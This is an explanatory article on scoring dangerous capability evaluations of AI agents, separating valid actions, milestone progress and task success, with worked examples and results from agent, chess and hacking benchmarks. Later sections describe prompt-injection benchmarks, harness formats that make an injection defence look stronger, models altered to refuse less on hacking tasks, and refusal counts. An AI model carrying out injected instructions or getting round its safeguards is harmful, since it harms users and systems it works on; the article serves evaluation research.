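# Scoring valid actions separately from task success in dangerous capability evaluations

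## What the validity rate, the progress score and the success rate each measure

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests on their own models, and government institutes and outside laboratories run them too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies and governments rely partly on these tests in decisions about releasing models. Alignment tests, by contrast, examine whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, because it may obediently help a malicious user.

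Evaluators cannot let a model carry out a real attack or build a real weapon, so they set it proxy tasks that require similar skills. Some are multiple-choice questions, and in others people attempt something difficult with the model's help. The scores discussed here come mostly from agent tasks, in which the model works on its own with software tools. OpenAI describes one that the UK AI Security Institute ran on models including GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had to compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final "flag", a piece of data that proves they got there. The institute switched off the model's cyber classifiers, which screen for hacking, to measure the underlying capability.

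### How text becomes action

A language model produces only text, so evaluators make it an agent by connecting it to a harness, software that turns the model's text into actions and enforces limits. At the start of a run, the harness gives the model a goal, a list of tools and the format for calling them. When the model replies, the harness extracts any command, passes it to the environment and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the agent submits an answer or uses up its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write in one run.

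A grader then checks what the agent achieved. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may say at the end of the transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

An agent can fail because its commands do not run. It may write something the harness cannot parse, name a tool that does not exist or leave out a required argument. It can also fail when its commands run exactly as written, for example by scanning the wrong machine or trying a password that does not work. An action is valid if the environment permits it and can parse and execute it, whether or not it helps the agent complete the task. Borderline cases are common, so evaluators need rules for them.

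### One hundred runs

Suppose evaluators run an agent 100 times on one task in a cyber range, a simulated computer network where agents attempt multi-step attacks. The task has four milestones, or defined intermediate results: find a server, log in to it, gain administrator rights and copy a protected file. They count a run as valid if the environment can execute every command in it.

Forty runs are valid. In ten of them the agent copies the file. In twenty more it logs in to the server, which is half of the milestones, and gets no further. In the last ten valid runs, and in all sixty invalid ones, it reaches no milestone at all. From these counts the evaluators can work out:

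- a validity rate, the share of runs that are valid: 40%;
- a success rate, the share of all runs that complete the whole task: 10%;
- a progress score, here the average share of milestones reached: ten runs at 1 and twenty at 0.5, divided by 100, or 20%.

They can also divide the ten successes by the forty valid runs to get a conditional success rate of 25%. Since every successful run in the example is valid, the success rate is the validity rate multiplied by the conditional success rate (0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10). Many other pairs of validity and conditional success rates also give a success rate of 10%. Each agent in the table below completes the task in 10 of its 100 runs, and the first row shows the agent just described.

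| Agent | Valid runs | Runs that stop halfway | Completed runs | Conditional success rate | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 10 | 25% | 20% |
| B | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 10% |
| C | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| D | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% | 55% |

Agent B completes the attack whenever its commands are well formed, so a small change to the harness, or a little training on the command format, might multiply its successes. Agent C's commands are always well formed and it still fails nine times in ten, so better formatting would not help. Publishing only the 10% success rate hides this difference, and adding the progress score would not show it, because that is also 10% for both agents. Agents C and D have the same validity rate, although D logs in to the server every time and C rarely makes any progress.

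We can expect fixed formatting to raise Agent A's success rate to 25% only if the sixty invalid runs were otherwise like the forty valid ones. If the agent garbles its commands mainly when it is already failing at the task, most of the fixed runs would fail too, and the success rate would stay near 10%.

The validity rate also depends on whether it counts commands or runs. If an agent sends fifty commands per run and garbles one in each run, its validity rate is 98% by commands and zero by runs. The agent may still complete the task, since it can often correct itself after an error message. Some successful runs are then invalid under the strict rule, so the multiplication above no longer holds.

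"Validity" has another meaning in the study of tests, with roots in psychology. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about what the benchmark sets out to measure. For agent benchmarks, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes task validity, where an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the target capability, from outcome validity, where the grader gives a pass if and only if the agent succeeded. In what follows, "valid" describes an action, a run or an output, never a test. The two senses are related, because a test of hacking skill that fails agents over a misplaced bracket partly measures formatting, which lowers its construct validity.

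### Ruling a capability out, or establishing it

Developers run these tests to decide on safeguards. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), their safety frameworks set capability thresholds, and a model that reaches a threshold gets additional protection if it could otherwise enable serious harm. An evaluation can inform that decision by showing that the model has the capability or by ruling it out, and these require quite different evidence.

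Failing a task is much weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than completing it is that the model has one. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a completed task sets a lower bound on what a system can do, but a failed task sets no upper bound, because better elicitation might have brought success. Elicitation is the effort to make a model show its full ability, through prompts, tools, fine-tuning or more attempts. They cite a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one class of software flaw. With a new harness, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt.

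*Declare and Justify* (2024), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, lists what must be true before a system's failure can be reassuring. Among other things, a system that fails the proxy task must be unable to do the harder, dangerous one, and the evaluators must have elicited its abilities adequately. If many of the system's commands are malformed, the elicitation may have been inadequate.

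OpenAI went through both stages with one model in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI stated in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached "Critical", a threshold for cyber capability in its safety framework. The company tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. By 1 September, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system during expert-led tests and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold.

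Developers often have to act before they know whether a model has a dangerous capability. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it applied stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that current tests across the field could not yet rule out a given harmful capability.

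This difference determines when a validity rate could be useful. In the example, ten successes establish that Agent A can sometimes copy the file, whatever went wrong in the other ninety runs. If there had been no successes, the evaluators would want to know whether the agent attempted the attack and failed or never got a command to run. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes a definition from philosophers under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". By that definition, ten successes in a hundred may not be reliable enough, and a run full of unreadable commands may not count as trying.

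### Which numbers to report

The argument for reporting only the success rate is that a model must complete a task to cause harm. OpenAI defines its Critical threshold in terms of functional exploits and end-to-end attacks. Well-formed commands that compromise nothing do no harm, and a reader who sees "100% valid" beside "0% successful" may mistake skill at writing commands for the ability to carry out an attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the outside laboratory Irregular, based its warning about risk to real systems on Astra's ability to consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities.

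Even task completion is an imperfect measure of risk. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, object that many papers treat it as direct evidence of risk, when risk also depends on how often attackers would use the capability and how much damage they would do. Valid commands are even weaker evidence of harm. Some evaluators therefore group all agent failures together. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, scores both invalid tool calls and wrong decisions as unsuccessful and separates only infrastructure failures.

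A validity rate is meant to help explain why runs fail. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, distinguishes "spurious" failures, which are easy to fix and unrelated to underlying capability, from "real" ones with no obvious fix. It lists refusals, software bugs and failure to follow simple formatting as spurious. A success rate alone doesn't separate the two kinds. For benchmarks with strict output formats, about a fifth of those they reviewed, Bean and colleagues similarly recommend testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, uses a language model to label each failed run, with separate categories for unparseable output, bad tool calls and reasoning errors.

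METR, however, tells evaluators to go beyond reporting spurious failures, either by fixing them and rerunning the task or by counting the run as a success. An evaluator who did this thoroughly would have few malformed commands left to count, and the validity rate would mainly confirm that the fixes had worked. METR describes its guidelines as reasoned guesses and had not yet tried them in a full evaluation.

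A validity rate also doesn't reveal every misleading failure. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. Among other faults, the grader rejected the answer "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed such bugs and used a less restrictive harness. The agent's actions could all have been valid even when the grader rejected its answer over rounding.

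A graded progress score can register change while the success rate is still zero. Suppose an older and a newer model both fail all 100 runs of the example task. If the older one always stops after finding the server and the newer one always gains administrator rights, their progress scores are 25% and 75%. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) prefers evaluations that capture such gradual improvement, for instance through milestones, to a plain pass or fail. It also explains that developers cannot test constantly, so they set a safety buffer, a margin below the threshold that gives them time to prepare safeguards. A score that stays at zero until the model completes the whole attack is of little use for setting that buffer.

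Partial progress may also contribute directly to harm, which weakens the case for measuring only success. CSIS compares an attacker's resources to a ladder that already has some rungs, and AI adds others. A criminal group that knows how to steal files but cannot get into the network would benefit a good deal from a model that always gets administrator rights but goes no further.

How much a progress score means depends on which milestones the evaluators choose and how they weight them, but an agent must reach at least one milestone to score above zero. An agent that uses its whole token budget to list the same directory over and over has a validity rate of 100% and a progress score of zero.

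## Deciding what counts as a valid action

Before publishing a validity rate, evaluators have to decide which commands count as valid and what total to divide their number by. Either choice can change the rate by tens of percentage points for the same agent on the same task.

### Four conditions a command can fail

Suppose the agent in the cyber-range example wants to copy the protected file. Its command can fail in four ways:

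- The harness cannot parse it, perhaps because a bracket is missing.
- It parses, but it falls outside the permitted set of actions: it names a tool the agent does not have, or leaves out a required argument.
- The tool exists, but a precondition does not hold, because the agent has not yet logged in to the server.
- The copying starts and then stops with an error, for example because the destination disk is full.

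A command that meets all four conditions is valid even if it copies the wrong file.

In *Embodied Agent Interface*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured several of these failures separately. They asked language models to write plans for household chores and ran the plans in two simulators. For one simulator, GPT-4o wrote plans for 100 tasks. All 100 parsed, 99 used only actions and objects that existed, with the right number of arguments, 53 ran to the end, and 47 achieved the goal. GPT-4o's validity rate was 100%, 99% or 53%, depending on how many conditions the evaluator applies. Of the 46 plans that broke off partway, 36 lacked a necessary step, such as opening a box before taking something out of it.

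Li and colleagues class the first kinds of failure as grammar errors and the later ones as runtime errors. A more tolerant parser or a clearer list of tools may fix a grammar error. An agent that tries to copy a file before it has access has made a planning mistake, and planning is usually part of the skill under test. If evaluators count unmet preconditions as invalid actions, their validity rate partly measures planning and no longer separates formatting skill from hacking skill. But the harness sometimes causes these failures, for example when the instructions don't mention that the agent must open a session first. If evaluators publish a count for each condition, readers can decide for themselves which failures to treat as invalid actions.

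Valid actions are harder to define for hacking agents because they often work through a command line, where error messages are a normal source of information. Someone looking for a file tries several locations and expects most attempts to fail. If every command that returns an error counts as invalid, an agent that explores thoroughly will score worse than one that only repeats commands that have already worked.

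### Actions, runs and final outputs

*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) reports validity rates by call and by run. Eight model configurations each received 206 office tasks, such as sorting messages into folders or arranging a meeting. The table shows four of the eight configurations.

| Model | Calls without an error | Runs with at least one call and no errors | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
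| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.7% | 94.7% | 33.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.7% | 96.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (reasoning) | 94.1% | 88.3% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 57.8% | 20.9% |

GPT-5 scores 34 points lower in the second column than in the first, and failed calls account for less than half of that drop. It made an average of 1.83 calls per task, or about 377 in total, and about 30 of them failed. Those failures can account for at most 30 of the 87 runs that missed the stricter standard. In the other 57 or more, over a quarter of all runs, GPT-5 must have made no call.

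A per-call rate leaves out runs with no tool calls, because they add nothing to the numerator or the denominator. In *MANTRA* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents follow written procedures, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied in prose and never used a tool in 21% of its failures on cabin-safety tasks. Across the whole benchmark, 76% of failures came from agents skipping a call that the procedure required, and every call they did make could have been valid.

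A strict rate per run has the opposite fault, which gets worse as tasks get longer. If 99% of an agent's commands are valid and errors are independent, only 37% of its 100-command runs will have no invalid commands.

Evaluators can also check only whether the agent's final output can be graded, as MLE-bench does with the files that agents submit to machine-learning competitions. Mistakes along the way then don't count against the agent, but an agent that has achieved nothing can still pass by submitting a well-formed wrong answer.

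### Early counts: AgentBench and AgentBoard

Malformed output was a common cause of failure when researchers began testing language models as agents. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight environments and sorted every run into one of five outcomes. A run could end normally, break the required format, contain an action outside the permitted set, use up its turns (or get stuck repeating itself), or exceed the amount of text the model could read. The table omits the last outcome, which was rare in the four environments shown.

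| Environment | Ended normally | Invalid format | Invalid action | Out of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 75.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 23.9% |
| Database | 37.9% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| Household | 13.1% | 0.0% | 64.1% | 22.1% |
| Lateral-thinking puzzles | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.5% |

The same models never broke the format in three of these environments but broke it in more than half of their database runs. Liu and colleagues explain that the database harness checked the format strictly and allowed no second attempt. They also suspect that some models fell back on a similar format from their training data. In the household task, the agent had to choose from a list of possible actions at each turn, and many models wrote something that was not on it. In the puzzles, the agent questioned a host who answered only "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". Almost any question was valid, so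 no run was invalid, but most agents kept asking until they ran out of turns.

In the operating-system environment, 75.0% of runs ended normally, but the models' average success rate was 10.8%. In the household environment, the two figures were 13.1% and 13.0%, which suggests that almost every run that ended normally had succeeded.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, reported validity, progress and success for the same models on nine kinds of task. Their "grounding accuracy" is the share of actions that are valid. Their progress rate gives partial credit for subgoals, which they labelled by hand for most tasks. For a task with K subgoals, the progress rate after t steps is

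r_t = max over i ≤ t of (1/K) Σ_k f(s_i, g_k),

where f is 1 if the environment's state after step i satisfies subgoal k, and 0 if it does not. One task is to put a clean egg in the microwave, and its subgoals are to open the fridge, take out the egg, wash it and put it in the microwave. An agent that takes out the egg and then wanders around the kitchen scores 0.5. Because the formula takes the maximum so far, the agent cannot lose credit later. For tasks such as editing a spreadsheet, f instead measures how closely the current state resembles the goal, on a scale from 0 to 1.

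To check the progress rate, four of the researchers rated the progress of 60 runs per task without seeing the automatic score. The correlation between their ratings and the progress rate exceeded 0.95 on every task. The progress rate also showed a clearer difference between weak models whose success rates were close. Llama2-13b completed 2.1% of tasks and had a progress rate of 18.9%, while Mistral-7b completed 3.9% and had a progress rate of 24.6%.

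Some models wrote valid actions more often than others but completed fewer tasks. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k wrote valid actions 76.2% of the time and completed 13.6% of tasks. Text-Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, wrote valid actions 58.9% of the time but completed 16.2% of tasks. Ma and colleagues infer that Text-Davinci-003 was weaker at using tools and stronger at planning. Vicuna-13b-16k ranked fifth of 17 models for valid actions, at 68.7%, but fifteenth for task success, at 4.3%.

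Across all 17 models with published figures for both validity and success, the Spearman rank correlation between the two is 0.65. This statistic compares the order of the models on the two measures, and is 1 if the orders match and 0 if they are unrelated. Models that wrote more valid actions therefore tended to complete more tasks, but removing a single model can change the result considerably. Without GPT-4, which came first on both measures, the correlation falls to 0.58, and without Vicuna it rises to 0.77. The progress rate correlates much more strongly with success, at 0.97, partly because every completed task also counts as full progress.

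The correlation does not show that repairing a model's invalid actions would make it succeed more often. A stronger model is likely to be better at both formatting and planning, and that alone would produce a correlation. The correlation also comes from comparing different models at one time, so it does not show whether high validity in one model precedes success.

Averages over nine tasks also hide some extreme cases. In a set of text adventure games, Vicuna completed no games even though all of its actions were valid. In a simulated science laboratory, only 22.8% of GPT-4's actions were valid, but it completed 52.2% of the tasks because it could fail and try again.

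### Losing by the rules and losing on the board

Chess makes the distinction easy to apply, since a player can forfeit by breaking the rules or lose by checkmate. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) recorded forfeits and checkmates separately. Each model played 30 games against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. On its turn, the model could ask to see the board, ask for a list of legal moves or make a move. It forfeited the game if it failed three times to give a usable reply or went ten exchanges without moving.

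The 15 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, forfeited 24.4% of their games on average, won 45.4% and never lost by checkmate. The 29 other models forfeited 71.9%, won 0.7% and lost 2.8% by checkmate. Nearly every defeat in both groups was a forfeit. These averages cover only models that scored above zero, and another 35 models forfeited every game.

A model could follow the rules without being good at chess. Qwen2.5-Max never forfeited, but it drew 29 of its 30 games and won none. Like Agent C in the earlier example, it showed no sign of skill. DeepSeek-R1 was more like Agent B, forfeiting 18 games but winning seven of the 12 it finished.

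Kolasani and colleagues then tested what would happen if DeepSeek-R1 stopped forfeiting. They combined its suggestions with those of a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, and used another model that was good at following instructions to send the final reply. The combination finished every game and scored 62.9%, counting a draw as half a win, compared with 32.3% for DeepSeek-R1 alone. The same method raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 41.9% to 78.9%. Formatting errors had hidden considerable skill in both models, although the helper models may have contributed some of the moves.

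DeepSeek-R1 scored about 79% in the games it finished by itself. A forecast based only on those games would have been too high. The helpers may have weakened its play, or the forfeited games may have been harder.

The ten-exchange rule also caused forfeits without any invalid action. Claude 3 Haiku lost 27 of its 30 games this way. In such games, the model typically asks for the board and the legal moves over and over. Each request is valid, so the share of valid actions could be close to 100% for a model that forfeits every game.

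### How the harness changes the rate

The easiest way to raise a validity rate is to allow retries. If each attempt has a 40% chance of being valid and the attempts are independent, an agent with three attempts will produce a valid action 78% of the time. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) allows ten retries after an illegal move before the model loses the game. With those 11 attempts, the same agent would produce a valid move 99.6% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since an error message may help the model or the model may repeat its mistake. Even so, evaluators who record only the accepted move would report nearly perfect validity for an agent whose first attempts mostly fail.

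Yao and colleagues also give the model a list of legal moves. Kolasani and colleagues measured how much such help matters by changing their harness but not the models. When they put the board and the legal moves directly into the prompt, so that making a move was the only action left, o4-mini's score rose from 73.3% to 96.7% and Grok 3 Mini's from 61.7% to 71.7%. When they kept the board notation the same but withheld the legal moves altogether, Grok 3 Mini's score fell from 63.3% to 36.7%.

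A more lenient parser can turn an invalid action into a valid one without any change in what the model writes. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave models the same 2,748 tasks with up to 32 versions of the tool list, all of which allowed the same actions. One version merged all the tools for a subject into a single tool, with an extra argument to select the function. Some models still called the functions by their original names, and the harness rejected those calls. The researchers then reran the tasks with a harness that inferred the intended action and carried it out. Success rose most on the merged version, mainly for the Qwen3 models and the smaller Qwen2.5 models. The newer Qwen3.5 models gained almost nothing because they had rarely made this kind of mistake.

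Evaluators can also force the format by blocking any output that would break it, a technique called constrained decoding. Liu and colleagues applied it to the first call of each run by Qwen3-4B, a small open model. On the merged tool list, success rose from 36% to 65%. In a version that required the agent to open a transaction, enter the arguments one at a time and then commit them, the constraint lowered success from 28% to 17%. In a third version, where the agent had to look up the argument names before using them, success rose only from 7% to 9%. Guaranteeing a valid first call helped a lot when the tool's format was the main obstacle, but helped little or not at all when the agent had to follow a procedure over several calls.

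In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) went furthest in removing invalid actions. They began from a chess competition in which illegal moves accounted for 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses. For each game, they had the model write a program that checked its proposed moves and prompted the model again whenever a move was illegal. In tests on 145 games, every move that passed the check was legal. Performance improved more modestly. The average reward over 16 single-player games rose from 0.673 to 0.745, and in 16 two-player games the model with the checker beat the model without it 64.8% of the time.

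In a dangerous capability evaluation, a checker that has invalid actions corrected before they are scored would put every model's validity rate at 100%. To measure how often a model's first attempt is valid, the evaluator would have to log the first attempts as well as the corrected ones.

### Invalid calls by current models

Recent models seldom make invalid calls in the ordinary office tasks used to test agents. *SafeClawBench* (2026), a security benchmark, includes 42 harmless tasks to check usefulness. All seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had a tool validity rate of 100.0% on these tasks, while their success rates ranged from 34.8% to 52.9%. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), 16 models each attempted 555 tasks with customer-management software. Only two of those 8,880 attempts, one of them by Claude Opus 5, ended in an error because the model called a tool that did not exist.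 Each model failed between 91 and 198 tasks, most often because it took the wrong action. Models may have made other invalid calls and recovered from them, which this count would not include.

EmailBench's rates of 92% to 99.7% per call are a little lower, and some of its models are older. In *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long tasks across many applications, models still invented or forgot tool names. For most models, runs with more tool errors succeeded less often, most strongly for GPT-5. *The Tool Decathlon* concludes that misunderstanding a tool harms performance. Causation could also run the other way, if an agent that is already failing starts trying tools at random.

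For tasks like these, validity rates no longer distinguish frontier models well, because nearly all of them score close to the ceiling. Models still have trouble with less familiar tools. Liu and colleagues tested two closed models from 2026, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, on 13 of their equivalent tool lists. Each model's success rate varied by 32 points depending on the list, and both did worst on lists with many tools. Some of those failures were valid calls with the wrong content, so the 32-point range doesn't measure invalid calls alone.

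This matters for dangerous capability evaluations because evaluators often build their own tools for them, and a model that formats its actions correctly for email software may not do so for those tools. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the formatting skill separately, but such a test only roughly predicts task success. Liu and colleagues tried it with a few dozen simple instructions for each tool list, and models' rates of following the format had an average rank correlation of 0.57 with their success on the full set of tasks. Running 36 of the real tasks instead gave a correlation of 0.72, and running about a hundred gave 0.81.

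## Counting invalid, refused and broken runs

Once evaluators have a rule for valid runs, they still have to decide how the other runs affect the score. In the cyber-range example, 60 of Agent A's 100 runs were invalid, and

success rate = validity rate × conditional success rate,

or 10% = 40% × 25%. This equation gives no information about what the 60 invalid runs would have achieved with well-formed commands.

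### The lowest and highest possible success rates

Evaluators can put limits on that unknown by assuming that the invalid runs would all have failed, then that they would all have succeeded. With 60 invalid runs, Agent A's success rate is 10% under the first assumption and 70% under the second. For N runs with s successes and u invalid runs, the limits are s/N and (s + u)/N, so the gap between them equals the share of invalid runs.

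These bounds settle a decision only when both fall on the same side of the decision threshold. If a developer adds safeguards once an agent succeeds in more than 5% of runs, Agent A would need them even at its lower bound of 10%. If the threshold is 20%, Agent A's range of 10% to 70% doesn't show whether it needs them. An agent with no successes and two invalid runs in a hundred has a range of 0% to 2%. With 60 invalid runs, the range is 0% to 60%, which rules out very little.

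*Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026), which studies an attack on computer-use agents, applies this method to runs where the agent's choice of product was unclear. For one agent, 38.4% of runs without the attack and 30.0% of runs with it were invalid, and the paper calls the resulting bounds "effectively uninformative". For another agent, the attack reduced the invalid share from 23.4% to 5.8%, so dropping the invalid runs could have distorted the comparison.

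The upper bound is a worst case because it assumes that every invalid run would have succeeded, although only a quarter of the valid runs did. The model may still be capable of a higher success rate than this bound. Agent C, for example, had no invalid runs, so both of its bounds are 10%, but better tools or prompts might turn some of its 90 valid failures into successes.

### Runs that the test itself broke

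Some runs end because a server crashes or the connection to the model drops. Evaluators usually treat these differently from the agent's own mistakes. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) counts running out of budget as an ordinary failure, but if a run still can't be scored after a rerun, it reports the two bounds. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) reruns any run whose outcome the test setup decided and replaces the old result with the new one. In some of its email tasks, the hazard appears only after the agent writes to someone. An agent that never writes gets no rerun, because its own behavior kept the hazard from appearing.

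When only a few runs are missing, the bounds are narrow enough to be useful. Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026), in *Abliterated, but Better?*, compared a DeepSeek model with a version that a third party had altered to refuse less. They used 80 hacking tasks based on known flaws in web applications, but lost two because the environment for one flaw did not work. The altered version's success rate was 3.85 points lower on the remaining 78 tasks. Over all 80, it would have been between 1.25 and 6.25 points lower, depending on the results of the missing two.

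Evaluators can also keep broken runs in the total as failures. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran MiniMax M3 on hacking challenges, and six of its 117 runs ended in errors from the model's provider. They counted those runs as failures because they wanted to measure the model and its provider as one system. The model's success rate was 76.5%, and would have been about 82% if all six had succeeded. In a dangerous capability evaluation, counting broken runs as failures underestimates what an attacker could do, because an attacker whose connection drops can try again.

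### Why the valid runs may not represent the rest

The effect of better formatting on Agent A's success rate depends on f, the share of its invalid runs that would succeed after the fix. The new success rate would be 10% + 60% × f, which equals the conditional rate of 25% only if f is also 25%. It would be 13% if f is 5%, and 40% if f is 50%.

If the agent garbles its commands mainly when it is already failing, f will be below 25%. But the longest and most complex commands may come near the end of an attack, so the invalid runs could include some of the most promising ones. In the chess experiments of Kolasani and colleagues, a forecast based on the games that DeepSeek-R1 finished alone was too high.

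Selecting only valid runs can also reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose each agent attempts an easy task 50 times and a hard task 50 times. The weaker agent produces 40 valid runs, all on the easy task, and 20 of them succeed. The stronger agent's 100 runs are all valid, and it succeeds 30 times on the easy task and 10 times on the hard one. The weaker agent has the higher success rate among valid runs, 50% against 40%, although it succeeded half as often across all runs.

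### Invalid outputs in a prompt-injection benchmark

In a prompt-injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a product review. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *InjecAgent*, tested whether agents obey such instructions. The test measures the attacker's success, so an agent that writes gibberish can look secure. Zhan and colleagues left invalid outputs out of their main score because they could not class them as successful or failed attacks. They defined "invalid" broadly enough to include needlessly calling the user's tool a second time, even though that action is executable.

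In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited four safety benchmarks for agents, including InjecAgent. They ran 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on the same 300 InjecAgent cases. The share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models. The table shows the share of attacks that four of the models resisted when invalid outputs are left out, counted as safe, or counted as successful attacks.

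| Model | Valid outputs | Left out | Counted as safe | Counted as attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 100% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.0% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.3% | 35.1% | 55.0% | 24.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.7% | 31.9% | 73.7% | 12.3% |

If invalid outputs count as safe, Llama 3.1 8B looks slightly more secure than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among valid outputs, Llama resisted less than half as many attacks as Gemini. Across 21 models, the share of valid outputs rose with scores on two tests of general knowledge (rank correlation 0.55). Weaker models therefore tended to produce more invalid outputs, and counting those as safe tends to make these models look more secure than they are.

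Wang and colleagues then checked whether the way they counted invalid outputs affected their broader findings. They had correlated resistance to injection with three other measures, after adjusting for general knowledge. The correlation with success on ordinary tasks was 0.16 with invalid outputs left out, 0.09 with them counted as safe and 0.30 with them counted as attacks. In the same order, the correlations were 0.28, 0.26 and 0.40 for avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.21, 0.20 and 0.18 for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). None of their qualitative conclusions changed. The counting method mattered far more for the scores of individual models, which a developer would look at when choosing a model.

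The harness can also make a defence look more effective than it is. *Heads of Security* (2026) examines Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections. In a harness that required a particular text format, the reported attack success rate was 0.5%, but 90–95% of the model's outputs were invalid. With the model's native tool calls, attacks succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 16% for the undefended Llama model. The defence therefore worked, but less well than it had appeared to with the required text format.

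### Refusal, inability and deliberate failure

An agent that refuses a task and an agent that cannot do it both score zero. *AgentBench*'s five outcome classes had no separate class for refusals. Kassianik and colleagues counted refusals on 39 hacking challenges, with three runs each. They tested three GPT-5.6 models twice, before and after OpenAI had verified their account.

| Model | Refused runs, of 117 | Success rate | Success rate in other runs | Success rate after verification |
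|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 79.5% | 86.9% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 65.8% | 98.7% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9.4% | 100% | 87.2% |

Sol's first success rate was by far the lowest of the three, but it solved the challenge in all 11 runs it did not refuse. Its bounds were 9.4% and 100%, and the lower bound was a very poor guide to what the model could do. Kassianik and colleagues do not attribute the later rise to verification alone, because the provider's systems may also have changed between the two dates.

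The forecast based on the success rate in the other runs was too high for all three models. One likely reason is that a refusal is counted only if the run also failed. A run in which the model refused at some point but still found the answer therefore stays among the "other runs" and raises their success rate.

Evaluators can avoid misreading refusals by counting them separately from valid and invalid runs. If a run is valid when the environment can execute every command in it, a run with no commands is valid by default, and a model that refuses everything looks like Agent C, which writes perfect commands but has no skill. If refusals count as invalid, a model like Sol looks like Agent B, which succeeds whenever its commands run. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 runs before using any tools, so its conditional success rate is undefined (zero divided by zero). Kassianik and colleagues attribute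 its 0% success rate to a policy filter and do not treat it as evidence that the model lacks the skill.

It would be equally wrong to assume that a failure must be a hidden refusal. Zabihi and Pelaseyed count a run as a refusal only if the model visibly declines a necessary part of the task for a safety reason. An error message, a missing answer or an early stop is not enough. They compared original and altered versions of two models on two sets of hacking tasks:

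| Model and tasks | Original version | Altered to refuse less |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, web applications | 17 of 78 | 14 of 78 |
| DeepSeek, software crashes | 17 of 120 | 19 of 120 |
| GLM, web applications | 23 of 78 | 23 of 78 |
| GLM, software crashes | 22 of 120 | 36 of 120 |

Only the last difference is statistically significant, and it would not be if a single task had come out differently. In separate tests through commercial providers, the original GLM model did better than an altered one on the same 120 tasks. Zabihi and Pelaseyed also looked at 41 cases, from these and some additional comparisons, where only the altered version succeeded. A language model found no refusals in excerpts of the original version's failed runs, but the excerpts were incomplete, so it may have missed some. In 18 of those runs, the agent had used up its allowed steps.

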